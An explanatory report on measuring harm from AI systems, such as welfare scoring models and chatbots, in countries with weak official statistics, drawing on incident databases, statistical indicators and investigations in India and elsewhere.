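# Monitoring Harms from AI Deployment in Countries with Weak Official Statistics

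## Official statistics, AI incidents and the gap between them

Monitoring harm from artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out where and how often AI systems injure people, cost them money or deny them their rights. This work relies heavily on records that other institutions already keep, such as death certificates, court files, household surveys and complaints to regulators. Many lower-income countries have few of these records. Deaths often go unregistered, large surveys depend on foreign donors for funding, and no office takes reports of software failures. Yet people in these countries use AI chatbots on their phones, and governments and companies use AI to make decisions about people.

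The following case is invented but realistic. The social ministry of a lower-income country pays a monthly cash benefit to poor families. Caseworkers used to decide who qualified, but last year the ministry bought a scoring model from a foreign company. A clerk now enters the facts on file about each family (its size, roof, livestock, schooling and phone credit), and the model produces a single number that estimates how poor the family is. Families rated less poor than a set cut-off get nothing. The ministry has put 400,000 families through the model, and some of those it dropped are as poor as those it kept. One is a widow with three children. Her house has a metal roof because a church paid for it after a flood, and the model rates families with metal roofs as less poor. This is an exclusion error, meaning that she is entitled to the benefit but does not get it.

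In a country that keeps good records, at least five of them could bring her case to light.

| Record | What it could reveal | What the invented country has |
|---|---|---|
| Population register | Which poor families exist but do not appear on the benefit roll | A register that omits many rural births and deaths |
| Appeals file | How many refused families objected, and how many won | No refusal letters and no appeal form |
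| Household survey | The share of poor families who get the benefit, before and after the model came in | A last round six years ago, before the purchase |
| Ombudsman | A cluster of similar complaints against one ministry | No such office |
| Press | Named families, and pressure for an inquiry | Two newspapers and some radio stations, all in the capital |

The records are also more useful together. A journalist who hears of three refusals can ask for the appeals figures, and a statistician can check those figures against the survey. Good records do not guarantee that anyone will investigate, but in the invented country, a journalist who wanted to investigate would have to start by driving to the villages.

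### Where official figures come from

Official statistics are figures that a national statistics office or another state body produces under set rules. The national statistical system usually consists of this office, the statistical units of the health, education and finance ministries, and the central bank. It draws on three sources.

A census tries to count everyone, typically once every ten years. It is expensive and soon out of date, but statisticians depend on its list of places and households to draw their samples.

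A sample survey reaches a few thousand households and generalises from them. Suppose the invented country has four million households and interviewers visit 10,000, or one in 400. The sample will then include about 1,000 of the 400,000 families that the model scores. If the model wrongly drops 5 per cent of the families it scores, it drops 20,000 in the country and about 50 in the sample. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the survey would put the true rate between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. (Real surveys visit clusters of neighbours to save on travel, which widens the range.) That is precise enough to show a minister that the model is failing, but not where, because with 50 districts the sample would include only about one wrongly dropped family per district.

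Administrative data, such as clinic registers, police files, tax returns and the benefit roll itself, are a by-product of running a service. They are cheap to collect and continuous, but they cover only the people the service reaches. Once the ministry stops paying the widow, she leaves the roll, and a shorter roll could mean that families have grown richer or that the model has dropped them by mistake.

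Sparse records also make AI models more likely to be wrong. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, note that lower-income countries hold fewer digitised census and tax records, and that their governments mostly buy AI that companies elsewhere have built for other conditions. Their example is Tanzania, where the government wanted AI to help it set priorities for road repair. The available algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads and did not work well enough on Tanzania's, which are mostly dirt. The government and a group of researchers had to label local images by hand and train a model from scratch. The government could see that its roads differed from those in the training data, but a ministry with no recent poverty survey has much less to check a poverty score against.

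### What "weak" means

Official statistics can be weak in several ways, and a country may have one weakness without the others. The register may leave out whole districts. The last survey may predate the AI deployment being checked. The statistics office may answer to the minister who bought the model, and so withhold damaging figures. Or the figures may be recent and honest, but nobody in government reads them.

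The World Bank tries to measure the strength of national statistical systems with its Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI), which replaced a capacity index it had published since 2004. Our World in Data's *Statistical performance indicator* (2026) describes the overall score as a weighted average, from 0 to 100, of five pillars: data use, data services (how well an office publishes its figures and helps people access them), data products (the indicators it produces), data sources (censuses, surveys and administrative records) and data infrastructure (such as standards and staff). The latest scores are for 2024 and cover 188 economies, according to the World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025).

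*Countries by SPI Overall Score*, a ranking that reproduces the Bank's figures, puts Norway at the top with 94.1 and gives the United States and Germany 90.1 each. Kenya (73.4), Nigeria (69.1) and Ethiopia (61.8) are in the middle, and Syria (32.4), Turkmenistan (29.7) and South Sudan (27.1) are at the bottom.

Income explains much of this, but not all of it. Mexico and Costa Rica, at 91.0 each, score above Germany. Senegal (81.4) is level with Iceland, and Burkina Faso (76.4), one of the poorest countries in the world, is well ahead of Qatar (68.1), Kuwait (63.4) and Bahrain (52.0). Equatorial Guinea and Libya, both oil producers, score 32.2 and 34.8. The World Bank credits Burkina Faso's result to a national statistics strategy that concentrated on standards, infrastructure and access for users. Weak official statistics and poverty therefore don't always go together, and a scoring model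 in a rich Gulf state may be harder to check from outside than one in Senegal.

The Bank's team compiles the score from openly available material, including international databases and the websites of statistics offices. A country that runs a sound survey but never publishes it will therefore tend to score low, while one that publishes poor figures on time may score well. The five pillars also don't include independence. Since 2016 the data services score has risen by 25 per cent worldwide, but the data sources score has risen by only 3 per cent. Offices have improved much faster at publishing data than at collecting it, and finding cases like the widow's depends on collection.

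### The vocabulary of harm

For the harm itself, the most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out after long consultation with governments and experts. An AI incident is an event, or a run of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

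- injury to people's health, mental health included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so, and near misses belong here.

The widow's case is an incident under this definition because financial loss counts as harm to property. The refusal may also violate her rights if the law entitles her to the benefit, and it harms her children's health if they go hungry. The model need not have malfunctioned, since harm from its use is enough. If a caseworker had noticed the church's roof and overruled the score before the payment stopped, the same error would have been a hazard rather than an incident.

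Because the definition lets a "series of events" count as one incident, a database may record 20,000 wrongly dropped families as one entry or as 20,000. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and that each jurisdiction may judge seriousness for itself. Both points are sensible for lawmakers but make it harder to compare countries. A definition also doesn't help anyone find incidents. The OECD's own monitor finds its cases by scanning the news, and *The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*, the article that introduced it, calls media reports "only the tip of the iceberg".

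Responsibility is divided between the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (here the foreign company), and the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people (here the ministry). The company knows how much weight the model gives a roof and the ministry knows whom it has refused, but neither necessarily knows both. An outsider may get no information from either. Anthony and colleagues describe how people in lower-income countries who complain to a multinational usually reach a regional office that deals with sales and local operations, while the staff who handle harm from algorithms work at headquarters, often in the United States.

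The remaining terms are for measurement. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, and it is the denominator of any harm rate. In the invented case it is the 400,000 families scored, and for a chatbot it could be the number of conversations. *Ascertainment* is the share of real cases that a given source records. If 20,000 families lose the benefit wrongly and 200 of them complain to a legal aid group that records their names, the group's ascertainment is 1 per cent. *Attribution* means establishing that an AI system contributed to the harm. This can be hard even when the case is known, as the widow's is. The ministry may have lowered the cut-off in the same month to save money, or the clerk may have typed one child where there were three. The OECD definition includes the words "directly or indirectly", so a typing error passed on by the model can still make an AI incident, but somebody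 has to reconstruct the chain of events using the entry, the score and the cut-off as they were at the time.

### How much AI is in use

The closest thing to a worldwide measure of exposure is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8 per cent worldwide, 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest release. The gap between North and South was 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and has since grown to 12.6.

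The "Global South" includes countries as different as the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and South Sudan, so the average is a poor guide to the countries with the sparsest records. For those countries, Microsoft's method matters as much as its numbers. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They use data from Windows computers to estimate the share of Microsoft's users who visit AI sites. They multiply this by a factor for how common computers are in the country, then scale it up for phones using the general ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

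In a hypothetical country where 20 per cent of Windows users use AI and computers are as rare as anywhere in the world, the desktop share would be 2 per cent, because Misra and colleagues set the computer factor at no less than 0.1 to avoid unrealistically low results. If mobile traffic is four times desktop traffic, phones add 8 per cent. After a small deduction for people who use both, the published figure would be 9.8 per cent. About four-fifths of that depends on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phone and computer as they divide the rest of their browsing. Misra and colleagues concede that such assumptions are difficult to validate.

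Where Windows data are too sparse even for this, or the population is under two million, they pool neighbouring countries and give each the regional average. In the 2025 paper, only 111 of the 147 economies had their own estimate. The pooling is visible in the country figures for early 2026, shown here with the SPI scores.

| Country | SPI score, 2024 | Estimated AI use, first quarter of 2026 | Countries in the region with the identical figure |
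|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 94.1 | 48.6% | none |
| Senegal | 81.4 | 13.9% | none |
| Burkina Faso | 76.4 | 10.1% | 11 others |
| Nigeria | 69.1 | 10.1% | 11 others |
| Ethiopia | 61.8 | 7.6% | 7 others |
| DR Congo | 46.3 | 8.7% | 4 others |
| South Sudan | 27.1 | 7.6% | 7 others |

Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, has the same estimate of AI use as Guinea-Bissau. Burkina Faso has a respectable statistical system but no AI figure of its own. The national estimates also don't show how uneven AI use is within a country. In Zambia, Misra and colleagues estimate that 12 per cent of working-age people use AI, compared with 34 per cent of those with internet access.

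By design, the measure also leaves out people who are affected by AI they don't use themselves. The widow may never have touched a chatbot, but she is exposed because a ministry uses AI on her, and data about visits to AI sites can't show that. There seems to be no worldwide figure, even one as rough as Microsoft's, for systems that score, rank or flag people who may not know it. Some of the usage records that AI companies hold on their own products are more detailed, but they also miss harm that comes from somebody else's software.

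The relation between what happened and what reached a file can be written in one line:

recorded cases = exposure × harm rate × ascertainment

If the legal aid group's list of 200 families were the only evidence from the invented country, it would not show whether 20,000 families had lost their income or 2,000. The list would be that long if the model wrongly dropped 5 per cent of 400,000 families and 1 per cent of the victims reached the group, or if it wrongly dropped 0.5 per cent and 10 per cent of the victims reached the group. The range is wider still if the ministry will not disclose how many families it has scored. The length of a list of cases depends on how much AI is in use, how much harm it does and how much of that harm is recorded, so the list alone cannot determine any of the three.

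## How a harm becomes a recorded incident, and where it is lost

People who want to count AI harms worldwide usually start with either the AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor set up on the model of aviation safety databases, or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both are public and get their cases almost entirely from the news, so the widow will appear in them only if somebody publishes her story and it spreads widely enough to be picked up.

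### Two lists made from news

Anyone can send AIID a report, usually a news article, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. By the spring of 2026 they had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most contributors forward articles they happen to come across, though a few run keyword alerts or use machine translation to search foreign-language news.

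The editors follow the rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). An incident needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, some harm or credible near harm, and at least one adequate source. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

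AIM is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The OECD uses OpenAI's language models to sort the events with AI tags, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A small model removes the obviously irrelevant events, a larger one checks the rest, and the models then classify the individual articles to confirm the label. Between 10 and 30 events a day remain (the OECD's page gives both figures). New articles are added to an event's entry for four days. If the story returns to the news later, for example because of a court ruling, it will probably become a second entry.

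In the spring of 2026, AIM held 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, about six times as many incidents as AIID. The ratio depends heavily on the subject. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children from public repositories. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM and 47 from AIID, a ratio of about 24 to 1.

Very few of the entries in either list come from Africa, which has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18 per cent of the world's population. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries supplied on average about 1.3 per cent of the incidents in AIM and 4.2 per cent of those in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Applied to the totals above, those shares give roughly 60 records in AIID and between 120 and 190 in AIM (depending on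 whether hazards count), for more than fifty countries over six and a half years. The AIID team searches African news sites and fact-checking services, which may be why its share is about three times AIM's.

Most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. The AI Incident Database's *Information manipulation actors in South Africa* lists a typical one from January 2026, in which an apparently AI-generated image led to an emergency investigation of a nonexistent fire at a Soweto high school.

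The lists also rely on a small number of people and newspapers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined AIID as it stood in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Seven entries in the submitter field, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for more than 70 per cent of the incidents, and four named people for about half. The Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times supplied the most reports. In AIAAIC, a similar public repository of AI incidents and controversies, the United States accounted for 47 per cent of incidents, and the United States, Britain and China together for about 60 per cent. India had 21 of the 905 incidents. AIID has more than doubled in size since then, and its mix of contributors may have changed.

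### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The widow's case could drop out at any of them.

A harm can be detected only if someone is able to notice it. The widow notices that her money has stopped, but she may not realize that anyone has made a mistake, because the ministry sends no refusal letters and she has never seen the rules.

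A harm can be attributed to AI only if someone recognises it as an AI failure. A person harmed by a model's score may have dealt only with a clerk who typed facts into a form. Unless somebody tells her that a model turned those facts into a score, she will blame the clerk, the ministry or bad luck. A deepfake of a president is rarely lost at this stage, because people usually expose one by publishing the finding that a machine made it.

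A case is recorded when someone writes it down and the record survives. The invented country has no appeal form, so the only record may be the ministry's own entry. A clerk who updates her file next year may overwrite both the metal roof and the score.

At the disclosure stage, the record has to reach someone who will report it. The legal aid group has 200 names in a cabinet, the two newspapers are in the capital, and the ministry does not want to publicise its errors (in most countries no law requires it to). Newsrooms also differ in what they consider worth printing. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified English-language articles from six countries about AI's negative effects. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 24.2 per cent of the South African articles but only 15.5 per cent of the Indian ones, so a biased model may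 be more likely to be reported in South Africa than in India.

Capture means that the database picks up the report. A radio item in a local language leaves no article for Event Registry to process. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that AIID's reports are almost all in English, and one prolific submitter told the researchers that searches for further articles on an incident sometimes end for lack of time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with what companies disclose to American investors, adds that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small foreign vendor that sells scoring models to social ministries is unlikely to be among them.

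The last filter is scope, which depends entirely on definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds that these are inconsistent across schemes. For instance, AIID counts a near harm as an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. AIID's treatment of aggregate evidence is a more serious problem for countries with thin records. Its editors normally class a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", a separate type of entry. A household survey showing that the model wrongly drops 5 per cent of families would be the best evidence anyone could produce in the invented country, but it would probably not count as an incident, whereas an article about the widow and two of her neighbours probably would.

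Each filter acts only on the cases that passed the earlier ones, so the pass rates multiply. This table uses invented rates to show the effect on 1,000 harms in a country with weak records and in one with strong records.

| Filter | Pass rate, weak records | Cases left of 1,000 | Pass rate, strong records | Cases left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Attribution | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 450 |
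| Recording | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 405 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 203 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 182 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 164 |

The pass rate at each stage differs by at most a factor of 2.5 between the two countries, yet one ends up with 36 times as many records as the other for the same amount of harm. The table also suggests where effort would help. In the country with weak records, 990 of the 1,000 cases are lost before any database editor or news-scanning program could find them. If AIID and AIM captured every published report, the final count would rise from 4.5 to 9.

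Real pass rates also vary with the kind of harm, which distorts the mix of recorded cases as well as their number. Suppose a country has as many wrongful benefit refusals as deepfake scams. Suppose also that people attribute 90 per cent of the scams to AI but only 5 per cent of the refusals, and that half of the recorded scams reach a reporter but only 5 per cent of the recorded refusals. If all else is equal, the databases will hold 180 scams for every refusal. Iradukunda explains the African records in much the same way, arguing that information harms are easier to discover than diffuse harms or harms inside institutions. The dominance of deepfakes in those records is therefore weak evidence that they are the main way AI hurts people in Africa.

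### One count, three unknowns

Ascertainment is the product of the six pass rates, and the recorded count is exposure multiplied by the harm rate and ascertainment. In the table, ascertainment is 0.45 per cent for the country with weak records and 16.4 per cent for the country with strong records. Suppose each country runs 100,000 families through the same kind of scoring model, and a database lists 45 wrongly refused families from each. In the country with strong records, 45 cases imply about 270 wrongful refusals, a harm rate of 0.27 per cent. In the country with weak records, they imply 10,000, a harm rate of 10 per cent, although a league table of recorded cases would rank the two countries equally.

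Dividing the counts by population, a common way to make countries comparable, would not help, because population is a poor stand-in for exposure and the division does not correct for ascertainment. Finding the harm rate requires measuring exposure and ascertainment separately. Asking the ministry may be enough to establish exposure. Ascertainment is harder to measure because it depends on cases that nobody recorded, although statisticians can sometimes estimate it from the overlap between two lists of cases.

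### A narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues start from a *monitoring question* rather than trying to repair the raw count. The question has four parts, called SORT: the Subject at risk, the Opportunity that exposes the subject to harm, the Risk event to be counted, and the Timeframe. For the invented ministry, it might be: among families on the benefit roll (S) that the model scores (O), how many lose a payment they are entitled to (R) per year (T)? To write the question, somebody has to decide, for example, whether a family that gets its money back after a month still counts.

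The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, in each of two periods, using the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

1. Read the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate. Incident databases supply a floor, since the true harm cannot be smaller than what they already list.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
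4. Abstain, if that range covers more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree.

Each use has become more dangerous if harm has grown faster than exposure, and safer if exposure has grown faster, even though total harm may have increased. Mengesha and colleagues call the second trajectory "mitigating" and use "escalating" when exposure and the harm rate rise together.

Their main case concerns chatbots and suicide in the United States. They wanted to know how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in each of 2024 and 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. Nobody publishes that number, so they estimated it in three steps.

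The estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Some 18 per cent of them were American. Scaling up to include rival products gave a rise from 34 million to 243 million weekly American chatbot users over the same period. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every month gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's own tests of its models, the estimate put the share of undesired responses at about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. The resulting estimate of harm was 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

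Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60 per cent to about a third. They classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to mitigating, 31.6 per cent to unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent to escalating.

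These estimates are rough. The growth in exposure reflects only growth in users, because the same October 2025 percentage is used for both years. The 60 per cent rate of undesired responses comes from a company's tests on conversations it chose for their difficulty, so it may be too high for ordinary ones. Even so, the exercise gives a sense of scale that the incident databases could not. For 2025, AIID had 12 matching entries, only six of them about individual people, and AIM's 77 matches fell to three separate cases once Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles. A bad response is not the same as an injury, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a valid reporting rate. But even in the best-covered country in the world, a harm that plausibly occurred in millions of conversations appears in only about ten recorded cases.

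For the invented country, most of the inputs would be missing or borrowed:

- *Users.* Web-traffic firms may publish no national share, and Microsoft's estimates pool many small or data-poor countries with their neighbours.
- *The share of users in distress.* OpenAI's 0.15 per cent covers its users as a whole. It may not hold for a country with a different age structure, and its detection methods may work less well in local languages.
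- *The share of bad responses.* Iradukunda cites research showing that models are less safe in languages with little training data, so the American figures would probably be too favourable.
- *The floor.* In the United States it comes from lawsuits and newspapers, which the invented country mostly lacks.

The calculation would still produce a figure. With a million weekly users, a rate of 0.15 per cent a week gives 78,000 conversations a year. If between 8 and 60 per cent of them go wrong, that makes 6,000 to 47,000 harmful responses. This looks like a national estimate, but nobody has observed anything in the country except, perhaps, the number of users. The range is well within two orders of magnitude, so the rule on abstention would not prevent its publication. An analyst there would do better to abstain, or to label the result as American and global rates multiplied by a local number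 of users.

For the benefit model, by contrast, the ministry's own server holds an exact exposure figure, 400,000, and a survey of a few thousand households could estimate the harm. Even a poor country can get both of the figures the method needs if the ministry cooperates.

Even with American data, Mengesha and colleagues often abstained. They could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, deepfake investment scams, or wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match. For the arrests, campaigners had documented about two cases a year, and seven federal agencies had run some 60,000 searches over several years. State and local police run most searches, but nobody keeps an inventory of them. The clearest result came from self-driving cars, because a US regulator makes companies report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose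 faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

### "Few recorded incidents, so little harm"

An official in the invented country might use the databases to dismiss the whole subject. The official could argue that AI must be doing little harm there, because the databases list hardly any incidents from the country and would list many if AI were doing much harm.

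The first premise is usually true. The second assumes that a reasonably high share of harms is recorded, and the invented pass rates show how much depends on that. If chance decides which cases get through, a list expected to have three records will be empty about one time in twenty. It takes 18 harms to produce an expected three records in the country with strong records, and about 670 in the country with weak records. An empty list would therefore be quite reassuring in the first country, but in the second it is compatible with several hundred harms a year.

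Even this is generous to the official, because harms from a single system do not reach the press independently of one another. One journalist's visit to one village may lead to coverage of all 20,000 wrongly dropped families, none of whom will make the news if nobody goes.

A lack of recorded incidents is some evidence that a country has had none, and its strength depends on how likely the records were to include any that happened. Where few harms get recorded, it is very weak evidence. Atherton and McGregor go slightly too far when they warn researchers that it is no evidence.

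The official has a better argument, which is that people in the country use less AI. This is a fair point. Other things being equal, fewer uses mean fewer harms, and part of Africa's small share of the records must reflect that. A rough calculation shows how much. With 18 per cent of the world's people and 4.2 per cent of the records, Africans are about a fifth as likely per head as other people to appear in AIID, and about a seventeenth as likely to appear in AIM. Microsoft's estimates of AI use in Nigeria and Ethiopia are roughly half its worldwide figure. If that holds for Africa as a whole, lower usage explains a factor of two. That leaves a gap of about 2.5 in AIID and 8 in AIM, which must come from lower harm per use, lower ascertainment or both. (The records go back to 2020, when the difference in usage may have been larger, so these figures are only a guide.)

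There are reasons to doubt that harm per use is lower. Models trained on other countries' roads failed on Tanzania's, and chatbots are less safe in languages they have had little training in. Usage figures also miss people like the widow. The small number of records does not show that much harm is hidden, though. Iradukunda thinks that many African harms go unreported, which is very plausible given the filters, but the database shares don't show how many.

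### Trends and changing bias

Comparing a country with itself over time can cancel out the undercount if the share of harms recorded stays the same. If AIID records one case in 200 both this year and next, a doubling of its records means that harm has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they say that their classifications are more robust than the estimates behind them, provided the way of measuring stays fixed.

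The way news-based lists record incidents has changed over time. The OECD classified events for AIM with traditional machine learning until November 2024, when it switched to large language models. It is relabelling the older entries, but until it finishes, comparisons between incidents from before and after the switch will partly reflect the change in software. AIID has depended on a few people. In May 2024 one submitter accounted for 23 per cent of its incidents. If such a person left, the drop in recorded incidents could look like a sudden improvement in AI safety.

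Journalists' interest also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposite effects on AIID. As AI usage grows, growing public attention produces more reports, but AI failures also become routine and stop being news. The paper guesses that the loss of coverage is much the stronger effect. The OECD notes on AIM's page that incidents have been getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. Its working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes, of which some are rising, some come and go, and some are declining. The undercount may therefore change at a different speed for each kind of harm.

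Even if the bias in a country's weak records were stable, the counts would be too small to track changes in harm reliably. With the invented pass rates, a rise in harm from 1,000 cases to 1,500 lifts the expected count from 4.5 records to 6.8. Counts of that size routinely vary by two or three from one year to the next, so nobody could tell the rise from chance. In the country with strong records, the same rise takes the expected count from 164 to 246, which is hard to miss.

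Small numbers also make the bias less stable, because a single new organisation can change it substantially. Suppose that harm in the invented country falls by a quarter, from 1,000 cases to 750, in the same year that the government pays for a fact-checking service, and that the service raises the disclosure rate from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected count of recorded incidents would rise from 4.5 to about 10, and the government would have to explain an apparent increase in harm when harm had in fact fallen.

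## Harms found by investigators when no record showed them

To expose the widow's case, someone would have to show that she was entitled to the missing payment and that the model caused its loss. Activists, reporters and researchers have shown one or both of these things for harms in India, Kenya and Nigeria that official figures did not record.

| Place and system | People affected | Who found the harm | First use and published findings | What official data showed |
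|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana, India: software that matches claimants to other government databases | Families refused subsidised food | Local activists, then reporters | 2016; press reports from 2020, full investigation in 2024 | The number of cards cancelled, presented as fraud prevented |
| Jharkhand, India: fingerprint checks and card deletions | Families refused subsidised food | Economists running an experiment and surveys | 2016; 2020 | Cancelled cards, described as "ghosts" |
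| Kenya: a model that sets health insurance contributions | Households without a payslip | Reporters who rebuilt the model | October 2024; May 2026 | Registrations, and the share of households in each price band |
| Nigeria: commercial chatbots in the hands of Boko Haram | People the group attacks | A researcher who interviewed former members | 2023; July 2026 | Nothing about AI |

### Telangana: rations and phantom cars

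India promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people, who collect it with a ration card. In 2016 Telangana, a state of more than 30 million people, began checking claimants with Samagra Vedika, a system that the company Posidex Technologies had built for the Hyderabad police. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes how the software looks a claimant up in as many as 30 government databases and combines the results into one profile. Names and addresses differ between databases, so it uses machine learning to estimate which records belong to the same person, a task known as entity resolution. If a matched record breaks one of the scheme's rules, such as the ban on owning a four-wheeled vehicle, the software tags the family as ineligible. Officials who wanted to overrule the tag had to give reasons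 and evidence.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. In 2021 the state refused to renew it, saying the family owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw, but the software had matched him to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

The official figures gave no hint of such mistakes. They showed that Telangana had cancelled 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, and the government initially described all of these as fraudulent claims. (Some of the cancellations came before 2016, so the software cannot account for all of them.)

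The local group ASEEM did much of the early work. It helped Bee find the supposed car's registration number and, through it, the real owner, and it collected similar complaints from other families. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020) brought the mass cancellations to national readers four years after the software arrived. S. Q. Masood of ASEEM went to court, lost in the state's High Court and appealed. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to make field visits to check all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. The judges also asked how the state had applied the 17 parameters behind the cancellations, The News Minute reported from the hearing.

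*How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* (Shrivastava, 2024) describes the two years that two reporters, Shrivastava and his colleague Tapasya, spent trying to find out what the software did. They filed more than 50 requests under India's Right to Information Act. Telangana refused to release the source code, which they wanted most, on the ground that the company had rights over it. Amnesty International (2024) could not complete its own audit of the software because it lacked access.

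Smaller requests worked better. In *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)*, Tapasya (2024) explains that she persuaded some of the people who had lost benefits to ask how the state had processed their data. The replies made clear that an algorithm had led to the exclusion. Such a letter is more useful for attribution than source code because it links the system to the denial of one family's benefits. Officials told her in interviews that they accepted whatever the portal displayed and looked into a case only if somebody complained.

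### How many of the cancellations were wrong

The court-ordered recheck produced the only official evidence of how many cancellations were wrong. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications, processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. The reporters conclude that at least 7.5 per cent of the cancellations were wrong, but the true share could be lower, because only about a quarter of the 1.9 million families applied and they were not a random sample. If the other three-quarters stayed away because they knew they did not qualify, the share would be about 2 per cent, or 37,000 families. If the applicants were typical, it would be 7.5 per cent, or 143,000. It could also be higher, since the poorest families may have been the least likely to hear about the recheck, and the officials who ran it worked for the government that had cancelled the cards.

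Telangana had previously said that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Even if that is true, the error rate could be much higher among families who lose their rations, because most of the families checked are entitled to food. Suppose the software checks 1,000 families, of whom 100 own a car. If it finds all 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, it will flag 145 families, and 45 of those (31 per cent) will have no car.

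Bee's case also shows that the cause of a refusal can be hard to identify. When she proved that the car belonged to somebody else, officials agreed that the algorithm had made an error, but then told her that her family's income was too high. The reporters found that this was untrue. Anyone who classified her case from the final letter would have attributed the refusal to income.

Other Indian states have had similar problems. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) covers several systems, including a family database in Haryana that marked living people as dead. Shrivastava and Tapasya found that this had stopped the old-age and widows' pensions of several thousand people. Although the error was easy to disprove, the pensioners still had to go through a long official process to prove they were alive.

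### Jharkhand: measuring exclusion by experiment

The ration reforms in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, used digital identification rather than AI in the narrow sense. A machine in the ration shop compared the customer's fingerprint with the one stored under Aadhaar, India's national ID number. The reforms matter here because three economists, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, measured how many entitled people lost out on rations. No one has measured such losses as well for Samagra Vedika.

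Jharkhand used a lottery to decide which areas would get the checks first. Areas chosen by lottery are alike on average, so any later difference in the grain that families receive must come from the checks or from chance. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of the checks without tracing individual refusals. The economists reported in a 2020 working paper that the fingerprint requirement did not by itself reduce leakage (grain that the government pays for but that never reaches entitled families). It did cut benefits by about 10 per cent for people who had not previously registered an ID.

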